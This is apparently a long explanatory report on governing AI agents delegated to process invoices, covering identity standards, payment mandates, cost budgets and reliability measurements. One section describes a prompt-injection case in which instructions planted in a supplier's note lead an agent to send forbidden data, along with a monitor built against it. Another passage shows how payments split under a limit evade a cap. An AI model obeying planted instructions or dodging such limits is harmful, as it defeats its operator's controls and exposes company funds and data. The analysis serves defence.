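NIST considers narrow, short-lived credentials feasible with today's standards, but companies lack an agreed way for an agent to show another organisation's systems what it is and who it acts for. Flanagan (2026) reviews several groups' proposals for this in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, is developing the AI Identity Management System. An early version by Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, applies existing standards and defines no new protocol. Two independent proposals share the name AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. Flanagan cautions in *OAuth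 Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that discussion in a working group does not amount to acceptance as a standard.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele, Parecki and colleagues, 2026), a draft co-written by staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, describes how a service can identify individual agents. An administrator configures the service once to trust the platform that hosts the agents, so nobody has to register each agent by hand. The platform then signs a statement that names one agent by an identifier it will never reuse. The agent exchanges the statement for a token, and the service's own policy determines what the token allows the agent to do. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, but Anthropic has enabled beta support for it, according to *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026). The draft covers only agents that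 act on their own behalf, not those acting for a user. It could therefore tell the accounting system which agent is calling, but the manager's grant would have to come through a separate mechanism.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists mostly of questions, such as how a company might identify its agents and which standards need adapting. It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the project does not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources. For now, an accounts department can expect little help from the project if a supplier's agent tells the invoice agent that the supplier's bank details have changed.

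### Signed payment mandates

A service can use a token to decide whether to accept a request, but settling a dispute months later depends on knowing what the buyer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, records this in mandates, which are cryptographically signed so that any later change can be detected. A buyer who is present signs a cart mandate listing the exact goods and price. If the agent will make the purchase later, unattended, the buyer instead signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a price limit and a deadline. A payment mandate shows the payment network that an agent took part and whether a person was present.

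Google designed these mandates for shopping, but an accounts department could use the same format. A manager would sign a record with the invoice number, the amount, the payee's account and the last permitted date, and the payment system would reject anything that differed. The signature proves what the manager authorised, but it doesn't prove that the payment was right, because a manager deceived by a forged invoice will still sign a valid mandate. Broad conditions are another weakness, because "restock fittings for under $5,000" leaves the agent to decide what counts as restocking.

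### Permitted steps, forbidden result

All these controls check one request at a time, and a series of acceptable requests can still produce something the delegator ruled out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could come from the accounts department. An agent has to reconcile supplier invoices, and its user wants the outside auditor to receive only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent may use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the only problem is where the file's contents came from.

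Their monitor keeps a family tree of files. When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Before the file leaves, the monitor compares the file's history with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown". In the auditor's case, the monitor has to consider what the agent did to the raw rows as well as whether the file came from them, because the permitted totals also come from those rows.

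Hossain and colleagues ran 24 attack scenarios five times each on two small open models. Without a monitor, the models carried out the forbidden action in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. With a monitor that could block actions it classed as violations or unknown, those counts fell to 6 and 7, and each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. In a separate test of 80 violations that built up over several steps, the full monitor caught 69, but a version that kept no record of earlier steps caught only 16. A version without the user's own restriction to compare against caught 30, so a general warning about sensitive actions is a poor substitute for a stated limit.

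The monitor relies on complete records, which a company with a dozen connected tools may not have. With gaps in the records, it caught 51 of the 80, and blocking every unknown reduced the completion rate for legitimate runs to about 77%. When attacks were adapted to the monitor, the number caught fell to 60. Larger models might follow fewer of the planted instructions, but the monitor doesn't use a model to track files, so its weaknesses would remain.

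The invoice agent could run into the same problem with its payment limit. If it may pay up to $5,000, it could settle a $9,800 invoice in two payments of $4,900, both permitted. To prevent this, the payment system has to keep a record of earlier payments and add them up for each invoice. Tallam notes that existing policy software typically checks each request on its own, and proposes simpler rules that depend on what has happened in the session. For instance, an agent that has read confidential material could lose the right to send anything outside. Such a rule is easier to build than a family tree of files, but it would also stop many harmless emails to suppliers.

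### One agent with three duties

Companies usually have different people register a supplier, approve its invoice and make the payment. An employee who did all three could invent a supplier and send the company's money to a private account, but when the duties are separated, the same fraud needs an accomplice. An agent with all three duties could be tricked into making such a payment without being dishonest, because a forged invoice and a letter from a "new supplier" could lead it to register the supplier, approve the invoice and send the money. The rule that bank details must come from the supplier register offers no protection if the same agent can add entries to the register.

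Giving three agents separate credentials may not keep their duties separate if one coordinating agent starts them all. Under the intersection rule, the coordinator can pass on only authority that it holds, so it must hold all three duties itself. This may not be visible in the log, since Tallam observes that current systems often reduce a chain of delegation to its most recent caller. The records would then show one sub-agent creating the supplier and another paying it, but not that both acted for the same coordinator. A check on separation therefore has to trace each grant of authority back to the person who gave it.

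The agents may also make the same mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that one weakness in a shared model can affect every agent built on it. A letter that deceives the agent creating supplier records may well deceive the agent approving invoices too, so a second agent's check adds less protection than a second person's would.

The invoice agent is safest when purchasing staff handle new suppliers and changes of bank details, confirming them by calling a number they already had. The agent matches invoices, makes the accounting entries and prepares payments. Someone in the finance team with a separate login then releases the payments, or a fixed script releases small ones after comparing them with the order and the register. The script doesn't read letters, so a persuasive letter can't affect it. This arrangement slows the process, mostly for new suppliers,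 and so loses some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

### The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile

Somebody has to write such a division down. The World Economic Forum's playbook, which it produced in May 2026 with the consulting firm Capgemini, offers a form for this, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one deployment in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent for invoices and for travel claims needs two. Its seven sections record:

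- the agent's identity and scope
- the workflow, systems and data around it
- its authority and the events with serious consequences
- the controls that enforce the limits
- the test evidence required before release and before any extension
- monitoring, incidents and changes
- sign-offs and the dates or events that require a new authorisation

The third section sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The accounts department might fill it in like this.

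| Class | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Read invoices, orders, delivery records and the supplier register; post entries for matched invoices; send emails from a template |
| Conditional | Prepare a payment, if the invoice matches and the account is in the register; finance releases it |
| Prohibited | Create suppliers; change bank details; edit purchase orders; release payments |

For every action with serious consequences, the department also records why it matters, whether it can be reversed, which check applies, who approves it and where to send problems. The form names an owner for the deployment and another person who accepts the risk. These roles are separate from the question of who is legally bound by the agent's actions. The playbook applies the intersection rule to sub-agents and asks companies to test before release that they can pause the agent and revoke its access.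 It also requires a technical control to enforce every limit, and critical limits may not rely solely on supervision by another AI system. Holmström's delegation contract addresses similar issues in less detail.

No evidence yet shows that the profile works. The World Economic Forum based it on working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, and describes it as an early contribution. It lists faster deployment and lower risk among the outcomes the framework "is intended to deliver", but gives no trial results, incident figures or comparison between companies with and without a profile. The requirement for technical controls has the best support, from enforcement experiments such as Hossain and colleagues', which tested software rather than paperwork. A company that completed the form but skipped the controls would be in the same position as Yue, who gave a clear instruction to an agent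 with full access to the inbox.

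## Budgets: limiting what an agent run can cost

An agent can stay within its authority and still run up a large bill, because every step of its loop costs money. A budget caps what a run may consume. The invoice agent's workflow contract limits a run to 60 tool calls, $2 of model use and 30 minutes. Some agents also need a cap on what they spend through their actions, such as purchases.

Providers charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. These tokens are unrelated to the access tokens that carry an agent's authority.

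### Why the same task can cost twice as much the next time

The harness sends the model the whole history of the run at every step, so a long run costs more per step than a short one. If the prompt starts at L tokens and each step adds g more, then n model calls read this many input tokens in total:

nL + g · n(n − 1)/2

With a 5,000-token prompt and 1,000 new tokens per step, an agent reads 95,000 tokens over ten calls and 290,000 over twenty, so doubling the number of steps roughly triples the input. A few unnecessary steps early in a run, or one long document that the agent didn't need to open, make every later step more expensive.

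Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted each task four times. The work took over a thousand times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code, mostly because of the repeated input. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. When the researchers ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

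The wording of the task also affects cost. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, tested one model, Kimi K3, on five tasks from the same benchmark, with each task described in twelve ways. Each version was run fifteen times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 2,700 runs. Cutting a full specification down to a short account of what the user wants raised the cost by 29.7% on average, though the uncertainty range was wide (5% to 59%). The increase was 13% on one task and 115% on another. Concrete test cases seem to be the most useful part of a specification, since leaving them out increased the number of steps by 7%, while leaving out the general success criteria made no measurable difference. Reasoning effort had a much larger effect than wording, with an average run costing $0.12 at the lowest setting and $0.56 at the highest.

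The two studies found that the cost of identical runs usually varies by a similar amount, although the figures they report look very different. Bai and colleagues report differences of up to 30 times, but that is the most extreme difference in their whole study. Smékal reports a spread of 1.34 times, which is a geometric standard deviation and describes typical runs. If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs cost between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times the average, and the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. Bai and colleagues found a factor of about 2 for the same comparison.

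The two studies differ on rare cases. A bell curve with Smékal's spread would practically never produce a 30-fold difference, so costs must be far less regular for some tasks or models. Smékal's tasks were probably too easy to show this, because the agent solved four of the five at least 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that costs varied most on expensive tasks, and that models generally spent more on tasks they all failed than on tasks they all solved. An accounts department should therefore expect the cost of routine invoices to vary by a factor of about two. The cap is needed for the few difficult invoices, which are likely to cost many times the average.

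### Forecasting the cost of a run

People are poor at guessing what a run will cost. In Bai and colleagues' data, 6.7% of the tasks that experts had rated at under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models did little better when asked to inspect a task and predict their own token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all the models guessed too low. Two older Claude models also spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task itself.

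Running the task once gives a better cost forecast. Smékal learned from four tasks how cost depends on wording and effort, then tried to predict the cost of a fifth. The typical error was 161% without running the fifth task and 36% after a single run that cost 11 cents. To cover the average cost of nine settings out of ten, a delegator would have to multiply the forecast by 1.9. A trial run suits repeated work such as invoices, but it makes little sense for a one-off job because the trial may well finish it.

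Forecasts also improve once a run is under way. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, used 11,712 recorded runs of 240 tasks by six models to build and test a forecasting program. It tracks how much text each stretch of work adds to the history, because that text is billed again on every later call. A 6,000-token scan that the invoice agent opens with 18 calls still to go adds 108,000 input tokens. The program's errors were on average 2.2% larger than those of the best rival method before a run began, but 27.8% smaller when it forecast after each completed call. It needs examples from the work in question, though. On an unfamiliar type of task, it did worse than asking the model until the researchers gave it 20 such tasks to learn from.

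Ouyang and colleagues then replayed 288 recorded runs with different stopping rules. A rule based on the forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed cap and let just as many runs finish. They did not measure whether those runs had solved their tasks, so the rule may have produced fewer correct results.

An accounts department could start by processing a few dozen past invoices and recording the cost of each. If the cost of repeated runs of the same invoice varied as much as Smékal's runs did, a cap at 1.5 times the average would stop about 8% of them, and a cap at twice the average about 1%. Handwritten invoices and those for partial deliveries need a higher cap than a regular supplier's monthly bill. A cap that is too low wastes work by stopping runs that would have finished. Smékal first limited runs to 60 steps, which cut off 112 runs, and 108 of those finished when allowed 120 steps.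 The lower limit mostly affected tasks with the shortest descriptions, because those took more steps.

### Warnings and hard stops

Under a soft limit, the software tells the model how much of its budget remains, and the model decides how to respond. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents receive their remaining token count after each step and must state how many tokens the next step will use. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) uses fewer messages. The software reports the remaining budget each time the agent has used another tenth of the total, and at nine tenths it tells the agent to finish.

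Models do not reliably follow such warnings. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a stated token budget when it was tight. Models are also bad at predicting when they will not finish. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took recorded runs by five models and asked each model at every step how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. All five underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that went on to fail, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their warnings are still useful, because stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

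A hard limit is a cap that the harness enforces by halting the run. The harness can count tool calls exactly and refuse the sixty-first. Tokens are harder to cap because the number a model call uses is known only after the call ends. Suppose the invoice agent has spent $1.90 of its $2 and the next call costs 40 cents. The harness allows the call because 10 cents remain, and the run ends up costing $2.30. Ye and Tan acknowledge that their system can prevent only the call after the one that exceeds the limit.

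The harness can avoid most of the overshoot by setting money aside before each call. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a program that estimates the most a call could cost, refuses the call if that amount would break the cap, and otherwise reserves the amount and releases the unused part afterwards. In 382 test sessions with real models, no run exceeded its cap. A four-line counter using the same estimate did just as well for a single agent, so a small company doesn't need special software for this. But cautious estimates stop runs early. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the actual cost, so a call that would cost 4 cents might be refused with 15 cents left. Counting the tokens exactly brings the estimate close to the true cost but delays each call by roughly one to two seconds.

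Khan's guarantee doesn't cover models that reason at length before answering, because providers may charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't restrict. For these models, the provider's reasoning setting has to be the main control. A provider-side spending cap is useful with any model because it still applies if the harness malfunctions.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

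When an agent passes work to sub-agents, their budgets have to come out of its own. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

Here cⱼ is the amount agent j consumes, and B is the budget for the whole job. The suggestion is to hold back 10% to 15% of B for coordination and surprises, and to divide the rest according to expected difficulty. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused budget returns to a common pool.

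Suppose the invoice agent has 100,000 tokens for a complicated case and keeps 10% in a reserve pool. It estimates that reading a long scan will take twice as much work as checking either the order or the delivery, so it divides the remaining 90,000 in the ratio 2:1:1. The sub-agent that reads the scan gets 45,000 tokens, and the other two get 22,500 each. If the scan takes only 30,000, the sub-agent returns 15,000, and the pool grows from 10,000 to 25,000. The agent can then give tokens from the pool to a sub-agent that is running short.

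The harness must deduct each such grant from the pool. Ye and Tan's formula for the available amount adds the tokens that finished agents return but doesn't subtract those the pool has granted since, so a program following it literally could grant the same tokens twice. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, avoids this by counting every call against the sub-agent's budget and the budget of each agent above it.

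Sub-agents that work at the same time can also break the rule by accident. If 5,000 tokens remain and two sub-agents each need 4,000, both may check the balance before either has used any tokens, and both will go ahead. Khan reproduced this error in a test, and the total exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. The total never exceeded the cap when the program made each sub-agent wait while another was checking the balance and reserving tokens.

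### What Ye and Tan's experiments found

Ye and Tan tested their contracts in four experiments with the small models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for revisions. The contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, compared with no token limit and up to six rounds without it. It cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461.

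The saving may have come with a loss of quality. The agents solved 37 problems (52.9%) with a contract and 42 (60.0%) without one. Ye and Tan point out that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but that doesn't show that the quality was equal. The p-value implies that the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

The source of the saving is also unclear, because the agents under contract had different limits and also different prompts, which told them their budget and kept them updated on how much they had used. Given the average and variance that Ye and Tan report, no run under contract can have used more than about 30,000 of its 50,000 tokens, so the token cap can't have stopped any of them. The saving must therefore have come from the prompts, the limit on rounds or both. Testing the same prompts without limits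 would have separated the two.

The second experiment tested the conservation law on 50 research topics, with three agents working in sequence. Ye and Tan report no violations, meaning that the budgets handed out never added up to more than the total. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it, and a 10% reserve on 100,000 tokens would not cover the extra 16,000. Report quality varied much less when the agents worked under contracts, but most of that difference came from one very poor run without a contract.

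In the third experiment, the model attempted 50 logic puzzles in each of three modes, which differed in reasoning effort and time limit. Success rose from 70% in the fastest mode to 86% in the slowest, which Ye and Tan present as a trade-off between quality and resources. Runs that ran out of time presumably counted as failures. If so, most of the gain came from the longer time limit.

| Mode | Time limit | Solved | Ran out of time | Wrong answer (the remainder) |
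|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Economical | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| Balanced | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% | 4% |

The fourth experiment used 24 exercises in writing messages during a crisis. Contracts with a quality threshold and a limit on revisions reduced token use by 23%, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything. The experiments give good evidence that limits and warnings prevent occasional runaway runs, but they don't establish that a budget saves 90% without reducing quality.

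### The $47,000 loop

Ye and Tan open their paper with a story that has become the standard warning about agents without budgets. Two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team noticed only when a bill for $47,000 arrived. Ye and Tan cite a November 2025 article by Teja Kusireddy on the website TechStartups. According to Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, the story had appeared earlier on the blogging site Medium. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces it to GetOnStack, a company developing a product to prevent such failures, and describes the account as partly a sales pitch.

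The weekly costs ZenML gives ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) also don't add up to the $47,000 the company supposedly spent over those four weeks. They total $25,658. Other details differ between versions. In ZenML's summary, the system helped users research market data for weeks, but in Alex Goryachev's version the agents were working on a single task "that should have taken an afternoon". These versions all seem to come from one account by a company with something to sell, and none of them adds an invoice or an outside witness.

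Smaller loops of this kind do happen. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets from the public bug reports of open-source projects. In the wider catalogue of 110 entries, which also includes missing features and requests, the largest group describes agents that keep retrying a failing step. The largest documented loss was about $2,150. Companies rarely publish their own accidents, so bigger losses may well exist, but the evidence that one loop can cost $47,000 is weak.

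Many ordinary runs can add up to much larger sums. Fortune (2026) relays reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI coding budget within four months, and that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without caps. A limit on each run would not prevent this. At $2 per invoice, 4,000 invoices a month can cost $8,000, and a fault that starts every run ten times can raise that to $80,000. The accounts department therefore needs a daily cap on all runs combined and an alarm for unusually fast rises in spending. If GetOnStack's weekly figures had been accurate, an alarm set at double the previous week's cost would have gone off in the second week, at $891.

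### Caps on what the agent buys

Lin and colleagues distinguish an internal budget, which covers the model's computing, from an external budget, which covers what the agent commits through its actions, such as money, time or storage space. An agent can place a $20,000 order with a model call that costs two cents, so a cap on tokens doesn't protect against expensive purchases.

Many small purchases can slip under a limit on each one, just as two smaller payments could settle an invoice above the agent's payment limit. Suppose the accounts department lets its agent pay for copies of lost documents, up to $50 each, without asking. An agent stuck in a loop could order 200 copies at $49 overnight and spend $9,800 without breaking the rule. The payment system also needs a cap on the total:

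spent + scheduled + proposed ≤ cap

If an agent has a weekly cap of $1,000, has spent $820 and has another $150 in scheduled payments, the system would refuse a further $49 because the total would come to $1,019. Leaving out scheduled payments would let the agent commit the same money twice. The total also has to include all sub-agents and all runs, or the agent could exceed the cap by starting a new run. A cap per calendar day lets the agent spend a full day's budget just before midnight and another just after, which a cap on any 24-hour period would prevent.

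The safest place for such a cap is outside the harness. Khan describes payment services that give an agent a prepaid wallet and refuse further payments once it is empty. If the department puts $1,000 in the wallet each week, it can't lose more than that in a week, even if the harness fails. Supplier invoices are too large and irregular for this, so someone in finance still has to release them. To forecast spending, the department can project from the average so far. When Lin and colleagues tested agents that managed a simulated warehouse, this was often as accurate as asking the model.

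### What a hard stop leaves half done

A hard stop ends the spending but doesn't undo the work, and the harness may halt the invoice agent at an awkward moment.

| Last action before the stop | What remains |
|---|---|
| Matched the invoice | Nothing has changed outside the agent's notes |
| Posted the accounting entry | The books show a debt that nobody has arranged to pay |
| Sent the payment request, no reply yet | Nobody knows whether the bank has accepted it |
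| Scheduled the payment | The supplier has not heard about it |

The missing reply is the most dangerous case because a clerk or a new run might pay the invoice again. In its own accounts, *Agent libOS* sensibly charges the maximum when it can't determine what a call used, and it keeps the open item on record for whoever has to sort out the run.

The harness can also prevent many of these stops. If posting the entry, scheduling the payment and sending the email take six tool calls, the harness can keep the agent from starting them with fewer than ten calls left, and pass the invoice to a clerk before anything has changed in the books. This extends the principle of setting money aside before a model call to a series of steps. The department also has to decide what the software does with unfinished work. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, the system submits the latest output when the budget runs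 out, even if the agent would have chosen an earlier one. That is acceptable for a test question, but an invoice agent that runs out of budget should never send its latest draft of a payment.

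## When delegation is worth its cost

A budget limits what a run can consume, but the run is only one part of what a delegated task costs. The delegator also pays to set up the work, to check it, to redo the errors that the checks catch and to bear the errors they miss. For N similar tasks, the average full cost of each is

S/N + r + k + p · [d · w + (1 − d) · m]

S is the one-off setup cost, which includes writing the workflow contract, arranging credentials and testing the agent. Each run costs r and each check costs k. The agent gets a share p of the tasks wrong, and the checks catch a share d of those errors. Redoing a task after a caught error costs w, and a missed error costs m. Without checks, k and d are zero and the formula becomes S/N + r + p · m.

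### Three ways to process an invoice

Suppose a clerk costs $6.00 per invoice and an agent run costs $0.40 on average. Checking the agent's work costs $1.50 and catches 80% of its errors. A caught error costs $6.00 to redo, and a missed one costs $200. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores set-up for now and assumes that clerks make no mistakes. The department has three options.

| | Cost per invoice | At 0.5% errors | At 3% errors | At 12% errors |
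|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without checks | $0.40 + $200p | $1.40 | $6.40 | $24.40 |
| Agent with checks | $1.90 + $44.80p | $2.12 | $3.24 | $7.28 |
| Clerk | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |

With checks, an error costs $44.80 on average (0.8 × $6 + 0.2 × $200). Unchecked delegation is cheapest at error rates below 0.97%, checked delegation is cheapest between 0.97% and 9.2%, and the clerk is cheapest above 9.2%.

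These ranges depend heavily on the other numbers, as the next table shows by changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Agent without checks is cheapest | Agent with checks is cheapest | Clerk is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Below 1.0% | 1.0% to 9.2% | Above 9.2% |
| A missed error costs $2,000 | Below 0.09% | 0.09% to 1.0% | Above 1.0% |
| Checks catch only 50% of errors | Below 1.5% | 1.5% to 4.0% | Above 4.0% |
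| Clerks also get 1% of invoices wrong | Below 1.0% | 1.0% to 14% | Above 14% |

If a missed error costs ten times as much, both thresholds fall to roughly a tenth of their earlier values. An agent with a 2% error rate, which was clearly worth using before, would then cost about $10 per invoice even with checks. The choice also depends on how many errors a human checker catches. At the original prices, a check that caught fewer than about 28% of errors would never be the cheapest option, whatever the agent's error rate.

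A check is worth its cost when p · d · (m − w) is greater than k. At an error rate of 0.5%, this holds only for invoices where a missed error would cost more than about $380, so the department could use a script to send those to a clerk and let the others through.

### Tasks too small or too dangerous to delegate

Set-up costs create a minimum size for delegated work. At a 2% error rate, checked delegation costs about $2.80 per invoice, $3.20 less than using the clerk. If writing the contract, arranging access and testing cost $8,000, the department needs about 2,500 invoices to recover the money. A company with 4,000 invoices a month would recover it in under three weeks. One with 50 a month would need more than four years, and would have to repeat some of the tests whenever the model changed. Below 2,500 invoices in total, governing the work properly costs more than delegation saves, and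 a department may be tempted to delegate without those controls.

Some tasks are too small to be worth delegating even once the set-up is done. If a clerk can rename a file in fifteen seconds, a 40-cent agent run is too expensive. Tomašev and colleagues assume that a delegated task is more complex than what an ordinary software routine would handle, but they give no figure for the threshold.

They also describe a limit at the opposite end, drawn from transaction cost economics. This theory explains why firms exist by comparing the cost of doing work inside a firm with the cost of contracting it out, including the costs of monitoring, negotiation and uncertainty. Applied to agents, it suggests that rigorous monitoring of high-consequence tasks can cost so much that using a human is cheaper. The $2,000 row in the table is a small example.

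### How errors build up over many steps

The error rate in the formula is for the whole task, and a low error rate per step can still produce a high one overall. If every step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, a 20-step run succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and a 69-step run half the time. With the original invoice prices, the 20-step run's 18% error rate makes the clerk cheaper, and at 99% per step, checked delegation is cheaper only for runs of nine steps or fewer. For a 20-step run to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.95% of the time.

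However, real steps are rarely independent. Agents often notice their own mistakes, for example when the accounting system rejects an entry that doesn't balance. An agent that repaired half of its errors would complete 20 steps 90% of the time instead of 82%. But it can repair only the errors it notices, and a payment to the wrong account may produce no error message.

An early mistake can also cause errors in later steps. If the agent picks the wrong purchase order, it will compare the wrong quantities and may post the wrong entry. Because errors cluster in this way, the average error rate per step is a poor guide to how many runs will fail. An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong makes an average of 0.2 errors per 20-step run. If every failed run contained ten errors, only 2% of runs would fail, though each would be hard to correct. The department should therefore count the invoices the agent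 gets entirely right.

### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of how success changes with task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, and the agent is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results.

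Horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that figure, which is wide because the test had too few long tasks. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of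 the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A 50% chance of success is useless for paying invoices, so the department needs to know how much shorter the horizon becomes at higher reliability. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in 2025, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every further minute of a task (a constant hazard). If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

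P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the same calculation as for steps, but using minutes. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, h, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of h. If h were 40 hours, the agent would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

METR's data fit the constant-hazard model only roughly. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but the measured figure was 25 minutes, according to METR's report as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a task takes humans increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, success would fall steadily across that range.

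Tasks of similar length also differ a great deal in how hard they are for an agent. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times out of six on only one task in 64. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks the agent can't do, and less of it from chance.

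A delegator who can recognise the hard tasks in advance can save money by delegating only the routine ones. Suppose 90% of invoices are routine, with a 0.5% error rate, and 10% are difficult, with a 20% error rate. At the original prices, sending every invoice to the agent and checking them all costs about $3.00 per invoice. Sending only the routine invoices to the agent, unchecked, and giving the difficult ones to a clerk costs $1.86.

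METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A longer horizon also doesn't show that an agent has become accurate enough for invoices. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same logic 4,000 invoices are 4,000 short tasks.

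METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, because software can check whether they succeeded and they require little knowledge of an employer's habits or history. The November update added work that requires judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such work within a year. It adds that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original ones.

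Estimates of that gap are still rough. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from general capability scores, so the exact factors deserve little weight, but other evidence also suggests a gap. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

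### Paid work to a client's standard

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety created the Remote Labor Index to test agents on projects that freelancers have already completed for money. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human evaluators compare each agent's result with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

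When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models and, for two of them, also an AI judge's estimate.

| Model | Success rate, human evaluators | Success rate, AI judge | Spending cap per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | $50 |
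| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Not reported | $150 |

Import AI (2026) reported a rate of 16.1% for Fable 5 in July. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, explains that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5.2 has since replaced Fable 5, so the best current rate is probably higher.

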